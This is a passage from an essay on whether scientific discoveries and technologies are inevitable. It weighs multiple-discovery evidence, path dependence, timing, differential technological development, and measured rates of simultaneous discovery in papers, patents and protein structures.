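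However, it exists only because people ignored Mendel. One reply to Wentworth's question points out that Mendel's work therefore had little counterfactual impact. The same was true of Cavendish's unpublished results.

If the chance of rediscovering Mendel's laws had been a constant 3% per year, a wait of thirty-four years would be unremarkable, but several people succeeding in 1900 would be a strange coincidence. The rate was more likely very low for decades and then jumped as more biologists turned to heredity. Someone who found the laws in 1899 would have been only about a year ahead.

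Edward Lorenz's discovery of chaos shows why a rising rate makes a singleton hard to judge. In 1961 Lorenz, a meteorologist, was running a weather simulation on an early computer when he noticed that tiny differences in the starting numbers grew until the forecasts had nothing in common. The simulation's rules contained no randomness, but it was still unpredictable in practice. His discovery looks like a candidate for a singleton if one asks only who else had noticed this in 1961.

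The objection is that Lorenz found chaos because he had a computer, and many more people were about to get one. If he had been decades ahead of everyone else, it would be odd that the discovery came so early in the history of computing. Suppose the chance of somebody else noticing chaos was 2% in the first year after 1961. If that annual chance stayed at 2%, the cumulative chance of discovery would pass one half only in the thirty-fifth year. If it grew tenfold per decade, along with the number of people running simulations, the cumulative chance would pass one half in the tenth. These figures are only illustrative, but in both cases Lorenz would probably have had no rival in 1961.

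### What would show that nobody was close

The same reply to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* also suggests ways to verify a singleton. Everyone else in a small field might say they had not been close to the result. Someone might find a proof in an antique shop after it had been lost for forty years, and mathematicians might immediately hail it as a major advance. Or a donor might put a billion dollars into a neglected subject, and major results might follow.

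Testimony is the easiest of these to get, but peers may be generous, and they cannot know what their students would have found a year later. Pierce's recollection of Shannon is close to the testimony the reply requires, but Pierce was a friend writing about 25 years afterwards. Wiener's complaint about a competitor, made at the time, suggests the opposite.

Gaps are also easy to misread. Wentworth lists Einstein's special relativity because, as he remembers it, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics twenty years before anyone understood what it meant. But McEliece used special relativity as his example of a discovery for which the times were ripe, and Einstein later said the same. Wentworth also lists Louis Pasteur's work on germs as the cause of disease, which came two centuries after the microscope. Pasteur needed more than the microscope, though, and the gap should be measured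 from when the last thing he needed became available.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an especially clear case of overstating how far ahead one person was. *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who treats the theorem as a secret that lay undiscovered for 358 years until Andrew Wiles had the faith to look for it. Readers of the essay objected that Wiles relied on concepts that did not exist in Fermat's day, and on papers that other mathematicians published while he was working on his proof. His first version also contained an error, which he fixed with Richard Taylor's help. On that account, Wiles may have been years ahead of everyone else, but not centuries.

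The same uncertainty applies to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which is a possible singleton in AI.

Making a discovery slightly sooner can still be valuable if later discoveries depend on it. Suppose a field makes one important discovery per year, always in the same order, and each is worth $1 billion a year from then on. Making one discovery a year early brings every later one forward by a year, so the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the sequence continues. Few fields are that orderly, and the continuing gain disappears if the next discovery is held up by something else.

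### Unequal output

Another argument for individual influence is that if a few people produce most of the important work, replacing them with average researchers would lose most of it. This argument does not require that any particular discovery was made only once.

Ilija Lichkovski makes this argument in a reply to Mechanize, the company whose founders hold that the path of technology is already fixed. He says they wrongly treat influence as evenly spread, when a handful of scientists account for most scientific progress. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Another officer might have followed protocol, with terrible consequences.

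Petrov is a good example of one person changing history, but a poor guide to research, because he had minutes to decide and nobody else could make the decision for him afterwards. If a researcher misses a discovery, others can still make it the next year. Lichkovski also points out that movable type had much greater effects in Europe than in China, where it was invented centuries earlier but printers needed thousands of characters. This comparison shows how much a technology's setting matters, but it is only weak evidence about whether Gutenberg himself made a difference.

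Jason Wei, an AI researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI, argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher's best five works are what count. He says someone can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one seminal result every few years. He bases this on colleagues, including a top researcher who he thinks would fail a basic coding interview. If he is right, average performance is a bad measure of what a researcher contributes to AI.

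But luck will also produce unequal records in a field that rewards rare successes. Suppose a hundred equally able researchers each run twenty projects, and every project has a 1% chance of a seminal result. About eighteen of the researchers will have at least one. Replacing any of those eighteen with one of the others would not change the expected number of seminal results.

Researchers differ in ability, perhaps enormously, but the next-best person may be much closer to the best than the average person is. Suppose that output among a thousand researchers follows a Pareto distribution, which has a few very large values, and that the top fifth produce 80% of the total. The best researcher then typically produces about 73 times the average, and the second best about 34 times. Replacing the best researcher with an average one would lose nearly all of the best researcher's output, while replacing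 them with the second best would lose roughly half.

The runner-up would also have to leave other work behind, and how much the field loses as a result depends on whether output comes from the person or the position. If it comes from the person, the field loses all 73 units when it loses the best researcher, however good everyone else is. If it comes from the position (the best problem, the strongest team, the most chips), everyone can move up one place, and the field loses only what the least productive position yielded. Counting papers or breakthroughs cannot separate these explanations. Studies of researchers who die or change employers, and evidence about researchers' pay, come closer to doing so.

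The premise that individuals differ massively in impact has its critics. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* was originally titled "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals", though its author later softened the title and some of the conclusions.

### Credit and the lone genius

Another objection is that people overrate individuals because science gives most of the credit to whoever is first. A researcher who narrowly wins ten races gets credit for ten discoveries, while the rival gets none. Prize committees and journalists also like to attach one idea to one name. *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* quotes the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, who attributes most ideas to large numbers of people each taking a tiny step or two.

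The essay replies that critics of the lone genius often set an absurdly high standard for working alone. Einstein discussed special relativity with his friend Michele Besso and credited those discussions with helping him understand it. But the two men's contributions weren't necessarily equal, and another listener might have been able to take Besso's place. This is a fair answer to the claim that all great achievements are joint ones, but it doesn't answer the argument from multiples, because several people can each work alone and still find the same thing.

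The essay's main case is Kary Mullis, who thought of the polymerase chain reaction while driving along a highway. The reaction copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeated heating and cooling. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. Mullis's colleagues reportedly failed to see its potential when he presented it to them, which is some evidence that they were not about to invent it themselves. But Kjell Kleppe and Gobind Khorana had described a similar process years earlier, without the repeated cycles that made Mullis's version so powerful. One reader guessed that someone else would have found it within five years, and the essay does not rule that out.

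The essay also argues that young researchers who are told that lone geniuses are a myth may conclude that long private thought is a waste of time, and turn to networking and routine papers instead. This could make future researchers harder to replace, though it has no bearing on whether Einstein or Mullis was replaceable. If enough people assume that someone else will soon solve a hard problem, fewer will work on it.

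## The case that the main lines are fixed and the timing and form are open

In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought even a tiny early change would send evolution down a radically different path. Clancy, who was interested in how far governments can steer innovation, applies the thought experiment to technology in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* He suspects that the major kinds of technology would eventually appear in any rerun, but that their timing, order and details could be very different.

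### Replaying the tape of technology

Clancy begins with the case for strong *path dependence*, the degree to which early accidents determine which of several possible technologies people use. He thinks even small-scale versions of the replay experiment show a noticeable amount of it. The space of possible technologies is also enormous if, as in Weitzman's model, inventions combine earlier ones. A thousand ideas can form more than 166 million pairs and groups of three. People explore this space haphazardly and leave most of it untouched. A few of the technologies they find get an early lead, often by luck, and then attract more users because they already have the most.

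A simple model shows how strong this last effect can be. Suppose two equally good technologies start with one user each, and each new user picks one with a probability equal to its current share of users. The technology that the first new user picks then has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority.

Clancy then argues that this case goes too far. The space may be vast but the useful part of it small, as may be true in biology. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved eyes separately, and both have a lens that focuses light on a retina, although the nerve fibres run behind the retina in octopuses and in front of it in vertebrates, which leaves vertebrates with a blind spot. Nature also has a limited set of regularities, which people can probably discover by many routes. And human inventors can look ahead and survey the possibilities much better than evolution can.

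Clancy's last point is that progress can continue even if good combinations become rarer. Suppose 4% of pairs are useful when there are a hundred ideas, but only 0.4% when there are a thousand. That makes 198 useful pairs in the first case and 1,998 in the second, each about twice the number of existing ideas. A society that can survey all the pairs can therefore keep its stock of ideas growing at a steady percentage rate. This explains how growth could be steady, but not why two societies would find the same ideas, unless both survey nearly all the pairs.

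Extra researchers also add less if the useful part is small and well explored, because they will mostly duplicate work already under way.

### Where chance enters

In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Mokyr (2001) distinguishes three points at which chance affects technology. Chance affects whether people acquire the underlying knowledge of nature, whether somebody turns that knowledge into a technique (a set of instructions for doing something useful), and whether society adopts the technique.

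He puts the first two in terms of probability. If *K* is the knowledge and *T* the technique, then

P(*T*) = P(*T* | *K*) × P(*K*) + P(*T* | no *K*) × P(no *K*)

People sometimes stumble on techniques without understanding why they work. Nicolas Appert worked out how to preserve food in sealed containers in 1795, long before anyone knew that bacteria spoil it. Without that knowledge, people overheated the food, which made it unappetising. Mokyr expects techniques like this to run into diminishing returns, because people can improve them only by trial and error.

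Multiples are evidence that P(*T* | *K*) is high, meaning that people who shared the same knowledge were likely to find the same technique. They are not evidence about P(*K*), the chance of having that knowledge. If the first probability is 90%, the second is 10%, and nobody could have found the technique without the knowledge, the overall chance is only 9%. The chance falls further when a result depends on a long chain of steps. Mokyr calculates that ten steps, each 95% likely given the one before, have only a 60% chance of all happening.

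The telegraph shows how available knowledge affects the form of an invention. Around 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that an electric current moved a compass needle. Mokyr considers what followed, including the electromagnetic telegraph, close to inevitable. Without Ørsted's discovery, inventors could have continued with telegraphs that detected a current by its chemical effects, which a Catalan scientist had proposed in 1795. Without batteries, they would have had Claude Chappe's semaphore, a chain of towers with movable arms. At its peak the French system had 530 relay stations, and in good conditions it could send a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, while a rider took two days. In all three cases, people wanted fast communication and would have had some kind of telegraph.

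Mokyr also gives examples of techniques that were possible long before anyone thought of them, such as the wheelbarrow and barbed wire. Even after a technique is invented, people may not adopt it. Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, distinguishes inventions that merely exist from those that are widely used, and in the first sense almost any invention is inevitable, because someone will eventually build a prototype. Mokyr's examples of societies rejecting a working technique are Tokugawa Japan, which banned firearms, and the Islamic world, where religious rules kept out the printing press for centuries, though both eventually adopted the technology.

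Sometimes the choice between techniques is close to arbitrary. After the First World War, engineers could generate continuous radio waves with an electric arc, a high-frequency alternator or a vacuum tube. Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why radio had to be built on the tube. That is probably too strong, since of the three, only the tube could also amplify weak signals.

Mokyr concludes that if techniques developed again from the same knowledge, technology would differ "in detail but not in essence". But he thinks the knowledge itself was a fluke of European history. He argues that without the West, humanity would probably never have had antibiotics or digital computers. Clancy's point that many routes lead to the same regularities suggests otherwise, but no surviving society is isolated enough to settle the question.

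The disagreement matters less for individual researchers, though, because rivals in the same field share almost all their background knowledge. Mokyr himself says that the knowledge is indispensable but the individual may not be. Someone could accept his account of the Scientific Revolution and still expect a competing laboratory to find next year's result if the first one didn't.

### The right idea at the wrong time

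Many people often have an idea long before anyone can make it work. The essayist Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that technologists are surprisingly good at predicting what will happen and bad at predicting when. His main example is a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers foresaw much of ordinary life in the following decades, including something like the smartphone. Few of them got rich from these predictions. When smartphones took off in the mid-2000s, most of the success went to two latecomers, Apple and Google.

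Virtual reality took even longer. People foresaw it in the 1950s, and decades of failed products followed. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blames the cost of components such as sensors, displays and batteries. But Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says someone could have built his headset for about $500 in 2008, several years before he did, but nobody was paying attention. Founders have some reason to tell the story this way. If Luckey is right, though, the headset's arrival depended on someone noticing that the components were ready.

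In 1970 the researcher Donald Michie reported a poll in which most AI researchers expected human-level machine intelligence in 10 to 100 years. He added that they largely agreed hardware was not the main obstacle. Gwern estimates that the resources of the time fell short by a factor of at least a million. Even a very gifted researcher probably could not have made up that difference with better ideas alone.

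Since nobody knows when an idea will become workable, Gwern thinks society needs people who keep trying it. He compares this to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The method picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. An option with a 2% chance gets one try in fifty on average, and a failure makes further tries rarer without ruling them out.

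A premature attempt can also speed up later ones if people remember it. Charles Babbage could not finish his mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Gwern suggests that Babbage should have aimed to show that a programmable machine was possible and that slow, bulky mechanical parts were the obstacle. Instead, people forgot his work and later had to reinvent it.

Gwern's evidence is mostly about who wins a market, not when a product becomes available. If Facebook had failed, its users would still have had social networks. Bad timing ruined many of the founders he describes, but their failures may have delayed the technology very little.

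### Why the order matters

Even if people will eventually build every possible technology, the order in which they build them can determine how much harm is done along the way. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and a complete protection against it in year 25. Between those years, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe per year.

| | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
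|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 20 | Year 25 | 9.6% |
| Protection three years sooner | Year 20 | Year 22 | 4.0% |
| Danger three years later | Year 23 | Year 25 | 4.0% |
| Both three years later | Year 23 | Year 28 | 9.6% |
| Protection six years sooner | Year 20 | Year 19 | 0% |

Both technologies arrive in every row, but the risk ranges from almost 10% to zero. Slowing everything down equally delays the danger without reducing it.

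This is the reasoning behind *differential technological development*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks*. He argued that people can affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what order, so they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to slowing all technological progress. The introduction *Differential technological development* reproduces the 2019 version, which gives most weight to existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse.

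Choosing the order is harder when people can't develop or test a protection until they know the danger. Researchers can't test a vaccine against a virus they haven't identified, and some problems with AI systems may not show up until the systems are quite capable. The same research can also serve both purposes. For example, a method for finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

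### Can anyone choose the order?

Barnett and colleagues, in Mechanize's essay on inevitability, deny that people have much choice about the order in which technologies are developed. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, answers that societies have changed that order before. His best example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels were cheaper for a long time, but people worried about the climate, so governments and investors paid for wind and solar power for years until both could compete. Drago thinks the same could happen with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

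This shows that people can bring a technology forward on purpose, but it may not refute Barnett and colleagues. They make an exception for technologies with substitutes, and renewable energy succeeded by becoming a cheap substitute for coal. Assistive AI would have to remain a good substitute for full automation, and Barnett and colleagues expect that it won't once machines can do whole jobs alone. Drago replies that people will pay for tools that keep them employed, and that human workers can still cover for AI's weaknesses. He presents this as a way to gain time, and he wants investment in such tools now, while ordinary people still have money to spend on them.

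Drago also objects that the claim about inevitability has become impossible to test. Barnett and colleagues say that people cannot forgo technologies with a quick, overwhelming advantage. If they judge the advantage only after seeing whether anyone built the technology, then every abandoned technology will seem to have lacked one. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which technologies qualify, as they do for AI.

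Another reply is that humanity can get better at coordinating. Past failures to control technology happened among rival states and companies that often could not trust or monitor one another. Better forecasting, negotiation and compliance checks might change that, and AI could help with all three. Nuclear weapons offer some precedent. Their numbers have fallen since the Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But nuclear arms agreements were made between a small number of governments and limited a technology that several countries already had. Preventing a technology from being built is harder, and coordination would have to improve before the technology arrived.

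### Cloning, nuclear power and the value of delay

Human cloning is the best test case for people who think societies can refuse a technology. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls that between 1997 and 2002 WIRED magazine regularly presented it as a future everyone should get used to. In one essay, Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism. Almost thirty years later, cloned people are still not part of ordinary life.

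Barnett and colleagues reasonably argue that one generation is too short a test. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait about twenty years for the clones to grow up, whereas a company can sell a better AI model within weeks of finishing it. Cloning is therefore weak evidence that governments could stop AI, but it does count against the broader claim that inventions follow quickly once they become possible.

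Nuclear power is a weaker test because, as they point out, it has substitutes. They accept that governments may delay or regulate even a decisive technology, but they don't accept that anyone can give it up permanently. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how valuable a delay would be.

A delay is most useful if people use it to finish something that would otherwise have come too late, as in the third row of the table. It can also outlast the original restriction. Drago describes nuclear power as once feasible but now too expensive compared with the alternatives, so a country that held back for a few decades may no longer want it. But delays also do harm. Countries that burned coal instead of using nuclear power had more air pollution, and if AI speeds up medicine as much as Mechanize's founders hope, delaying it would make patients wait longer for better treatment.

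A year's delay in more capable models would be valuable for AI safety if researchers could spend it solving problems that already appear in current models, but much less valuable if the problems they most need to study appear only in the next generation.

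## How often the same discovery is made more than once

Lists of discoveries made more than once can't show how likely it is that somebody else would have made a given discovery, because they don't include the total number of discoveries. The 148 cases that Ogburn and Thomas collected would be strong evidence that discoveries are usually made more than once if scientists had made only 200 by 1922, but very weak evidence if they had made 200,000. To estimate the rate, someone has to start with a set of discoveries chosen without regard to how many people made each one, then count those with more than one discoverer.

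Clancy brings together several studies that use papers and patents to measure how often the same discovery is made more than once. The studies use very different methods, but nearly all find low rates.

### Papers

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said a rival had scooped them (published their result first) at least once in their careers, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A scientist who runs that risk forty times has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once, which is consistent with the career figure. The 1.2% is probably a little low, because anyone who had dropped a project after seeing a rival's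 paper would no longer have called it current.

Surveys rely on scientists' memories and on their judgement of what counts as the same result. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by using the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require authors to deposit a structure before publication, and the database keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the deposit. If two teams deposit the same structure before either one becomes public, neither can have copied the other's finished result.

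Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the data, or 5%. Every race has a winner, so a team's risk of losing one was lower, about 3%. Clancy, who used an earlier version of the study, reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance of being scooped between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, about nine times the measured rate. This weakens Merton's argument that scientists would not care so much about priority unless rivals were close behind, because structural biologists, at least, expect to be scooped far more often than they are.

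Painter and colleagues (2020) compiled the technical terms that appeared in evolutionary medicine papers from 1991 to 2006, then searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for new ones. A new term usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field. Of 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in two or more papers from the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the rate of independent discovery was closer to 2–3%.

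Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that other scientists routinely cite together, in the same brackets, as if the two shared credit for one finding. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, a rate of less than 0.04%. But most papers could not have qualified, because the method requires papers with several citations and access to the full text of the articles that cite them. If one paper in ten could have qualified, the rate is about 0.4%, and if one in a hundred could, it is nearly 4%. Bikard's collection is useful for studying simultaneous discoveries, but it is little help in estimating how common they are.

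### Patents

Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the years in which the disputes probably began. Even if every interference involved independent invention, the rate of simultaneous invention would be only 0.02%.

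That counts only clashes that the patent office formally took up, at about the time of the original invention. To look for later reinvention, Clancy uses data on 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Over roughly the next decade, examiners cited about 14% of them as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many applicants start with a broad claim and narrow it after a rejection, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the two inventions were the same. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of these rejections ended the whole application, so at most 8% of patents were reinvented per decade, or about 0.8% a year.

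He doesn't put much weight on the 8% because it is biased in both directions. It leaves out inventors who found an earlier patent in the records and stopped, but it includes people who copied a patent and hoped the examiner wouldn't notice.

A change in patent rules gives some idea of how many inventors stop when they learn of someone else's work. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, which could take years. It later began publishing most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that earlier publication reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5–15%. This is unusually direct evidence of the forestalling that Merton proposed, but the effect is modest, since most of the overlapping applications were still filed.

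### From a project's risk to a twenty-year wait

If we treat the 2–3% risk as a yearly rediscovery rate, as Clancy does, a dropped idea has a 54–67% chance of not being rediscovered within twenty years. At the patent rate of 0.8% a year, that chance is 85%.

These results depend heavily on how long a period the 2–3% covers. Clancy assumes it covers a project lasting a year, or perhaps two, but Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the few months between deposit and release. If that gap lasts four months and the risk stays constant, the yearly rate is nearly 9%, and the chance that a dropped structure is still missing after twenty years falls to 16%.

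The 9% figure may be too high, because rival teams often start work at about the same time, prompted by the same new technique or finding. The risk may therefore be greatest in the months that Hill and Stein measured, and interest may fade if nobody succeeds then. Nobody has followed dropped projects for long enough to find out, so both 16% and 67% are defensible guesses for an ordinary protein structure.

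Protein structures may also be unusually easy to rediscover. A protein has one correct structure, so two competent teams that choose the same protein will get the same answer. In a field with more open-ended questions, two teams could start with the same question and make different discoveries.

### Promising problems attract more people

The rate also varies widely between discoveries. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using facts available before anyone started work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations had many more teams working on them. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures with several discoverers received 26 citations in their first five years, compared with 17 for the others.

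Other data suggest the same thing. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to report having been scooped, even after he accounted for how many papers they had written. More valuable patents are also more likely to block a later application.

If an important discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year instead of 2–3%, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy chose the 10% as an illustration, so the 12% isn't a measurement. But a higher yearly chance does make a discovery less likely to stay missing, which explains why there can be long lists of famous multiples even though most papers have no second discoverer.

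Competition may also affect the quality of a discovery. Hill and Stein found that teams in crowded races hurry and produce worse protein structures. With one fewer competitor, a structure might be published slightly later but be more accurate.

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list of inventions that changed history, and looked for other people who had been working on each one. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them (55%). In 72 cases (38%), more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. The rate of parallel efforts didn't change much over the period, and it was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

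The 55% figure is higher than the 38% figure because Potter included serious attempts that failed and written descriptions of mechanisms that could plausibly have worked. The transistor qualifies because of a 1926 patent by the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who probably never built his device and almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time. Potter tried to leave out copies. He excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, for example, because Hancock had reverse-engineered a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But Potter generally accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent.

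Parallel efforts also don't guarantee that if one person fails to make a discovery, another soon will. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. A historian in 1800 could have found several people working on the problem, but no good reaper was about to appear.

### Ideas that look important only afterwards

Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust, but the branches and twigs are not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only after someone has made them. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, another may not succeed for a very long time.

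Potter is less worried. His list has a high rate of multiples, even though it includes both inventions that people wanted in advance, such as the miner's safety lamp, and others whose value they saw only later, such as electrical induction. He calls this weak evidence because he hasn't worked out a separate rate for each kind.

A bigger problem is that the list includes only inventions that someone made. If a valuable idea that looked unpromising had only one chance of discovery in the nineteenth century and nobody took it, it isn't among the 190. The fragile ideas on the list may well be less fragile than the ones people missed.

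A case from mathematics partly supports each of them. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) describes a theorem about groups of permutations (ways of rearranging objects) that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870, but mathematicians had overlooked it. One explanation for both the neglect and the simultaneous proofs is that the theorem wasn't much use until mathematicians were close to completing a classification of the groups from which all finite groups are built.

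Some ideas depend on particular people only until another development shows why they matter. Electrical induction is different, because people had to see the effect before they could think of building generators with it. It seems that one person's absence could delay ideas of this kind the longest.

### Divided by war and politics

All of these rates come from periods when scientists could read one another's work. Wars and political blocs have sometimes interrupted that access for years, which allows a longer test of how often the same discovery is made independently.

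In the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, if at all, and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85%. They also translated paper titles into English and measured how similar each one was to the closest titles from other countries. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the closest German papers as to the closest American ones. Papers from the two sides then became less similar every year until the war ended, and the similarity didn't fully recover afterwards.

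If the state of knowledge alone determined what scientists did next, two communities that started with the same knowledge should have continued to do more similar work. But titles show only what people worked on rather than what they found, and the war itself gave each side different problems. Four years is also a short time compared with a wait of twenty years.

The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Soviet and American mathematics diverged. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow whose students included Vladimir Arnold, and American mathematicians did far less work in the areas the two men developed than the size of the American community would suggest. Persi Diaconis, at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the barriers fell, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done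 a lot of work on problems of that kind.

Suppose that American and Soviet mathematicians each made discoveries at a steady pace for 45 years, that no results crossed the border, and that each side had a 2–3% chance per year of independently finding any given result of the other's. At the end, roughly 55–66% of one side's discoveries would still be unknown to the other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians started citing Soviet papers much more. But Clancy notes that neither the total number of papers nor their citations changed much, which is surprising if so much was missing. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or Americans may have found them independently.

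At least one very important result turned up in both the Soviet Union and the West. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a certain problem in logic is as hard as any in a huge class of search problems. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found something roughly equivalent at about the same time. Whitty also describes a multiple from two much more isolated cultures. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for adding up powers, were published posthumously in Japan in 1712, in the work of Takakazu Seki, and in Switzerland in 1713, in the work of Jacob Bernoulli. These cases show that isolation doesn't stop people from finding the same thing, but they don't show how often it happens. Clancy suggests a better test, which is to take the hundred most cited Soviet results that never reached the West and count how many were also found by Western mathematicians, but no one seems to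 have done it.

### The Poisson model

Another approach is to infer the missing denominator from the multiples, using the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance of producing it. In 1978, following Merton's work, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton examined how well the distribution fits independent discoveries.

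Suppose there are a thousand findable results and a thousand researchers, and each researcher finds one result at random. The chance that all of them miss a particular result is 0.999^1000, or 37%. More generally, if *m* is the average number of discoverers per findable result, the chance that a result has exactly *k* discoverers is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *k*. With an average of one, 37% of results have no discoverer, 37% have one and 26% have two or more.

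The formula also implies that the number of results with three discoverers, divided by the number with two, is *m*/3. If a catalogue has one triple for every three doubles, *m* is therefore 1, and we can then use the model to calculate the numbers of singletons and missed results, which nobody could count.

Whether this supports inevitability depends on the average, *m*. When *m* is 1, more than a third of the results that could be found are missed, even though multiples make up 42% of those that are found, a share that seems to support Merton. If one of the thousand researchers drops out, there is a 37% chance that no one else finds the result they would have found. The average would have to be about 4.6 for fewer than 1% of results to be missed.

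The table applies the model to the measured rates for protein structures and major inventions.

| | Known results with more than one discoverer | Implied average (*m*) | Implied share that nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | 2.9% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Major inventions, counting successes and near-successes | 38% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Major inventions, counting any parallel effort | 55% | 1.4 | 24% |

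The table shows that a high rate of multiples is compatible with a lot of missed discoveries. Its last column is not a serious estimate of their number. The protein figure counts only discoveries made within months of each other, and publication stops many people who would otherwise have made the same discovery later.

### Long tails

The largest test of the model comes from Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They started with more than 40 million journal articles and selected papers that had at least 100 citations and seemed to have displaced earlier work. To measure displacement, they used the *disruption index*, which sorts later papers into three groups:

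*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. If *i* is 80, *j* is 10 and *k* is 110, *D* is 0.35. A high score means that people cite the new paper instead of the work it was based on. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.88.

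This left 12,564 papers with a score above 0.2. Li and colleagues treated papers with the same most cited reference as multiples. The distribution of group sizes had a long tail, with many more large groups than the Poisson model predicts. They found the same pattern in Merton's catalogue, in a collection of 1,434 multiples that Simonton had spent a decade assembling, and in data on protein structures.

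They conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that he was right about inevitability, because breakthroughs come in multiples and arise from their historical context. However, the long tail is what one would expect if many people look for a few results and almost nobody looks for most of the others. That would weaken Merton's case, because for any given average number of discoverers per result, unequal attention increases the share of results that nobody finds. Suppose that 90% of findable results have an average of 0.1 discoverers and the other 10% have an average of 9.1. The overall average is 1, but 81% of results have no discoverer, compared with 37% if attention were equal.

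It also makes the old catalogues useless for estimating how many results have been missed, since nearly all the multiples in them would come from the crowded 10%. In this example, 10% of results are multiples and 8% are singletons, so someone who looked only at known discoveries would think most of them had more than one discoverer.

Whitty suggests that the number of mathematicians who could discover a result depends on how accessible the necessary ideas and techniques are. An "unlocking idea" can bring a result within many people's reach, as when a 2005 breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers led to independent advances by Yitang Zhang and James Maynard in 2013. Other proofs need techniques that only a small, well-coordinated group can use. In 1998 Tom Fowler proved a conjecture about colouring graphs in his doctoral thesis, using methods in which his supervisor was a leading expert.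 Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it that year.

Li and colleagues' data can't show whether discoveries are inevitable, because their sample includes only successful papers and therefore no missed discoveries.

### When are two discoveries the same?

A more basic problem is that two papers that displace the same reference may not have made the same discovery. Li and colleagues show that a highly disruptive paper and its most cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if fields were assigned at random. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, and they compared a paper with its reference, not two papers that share a reference.

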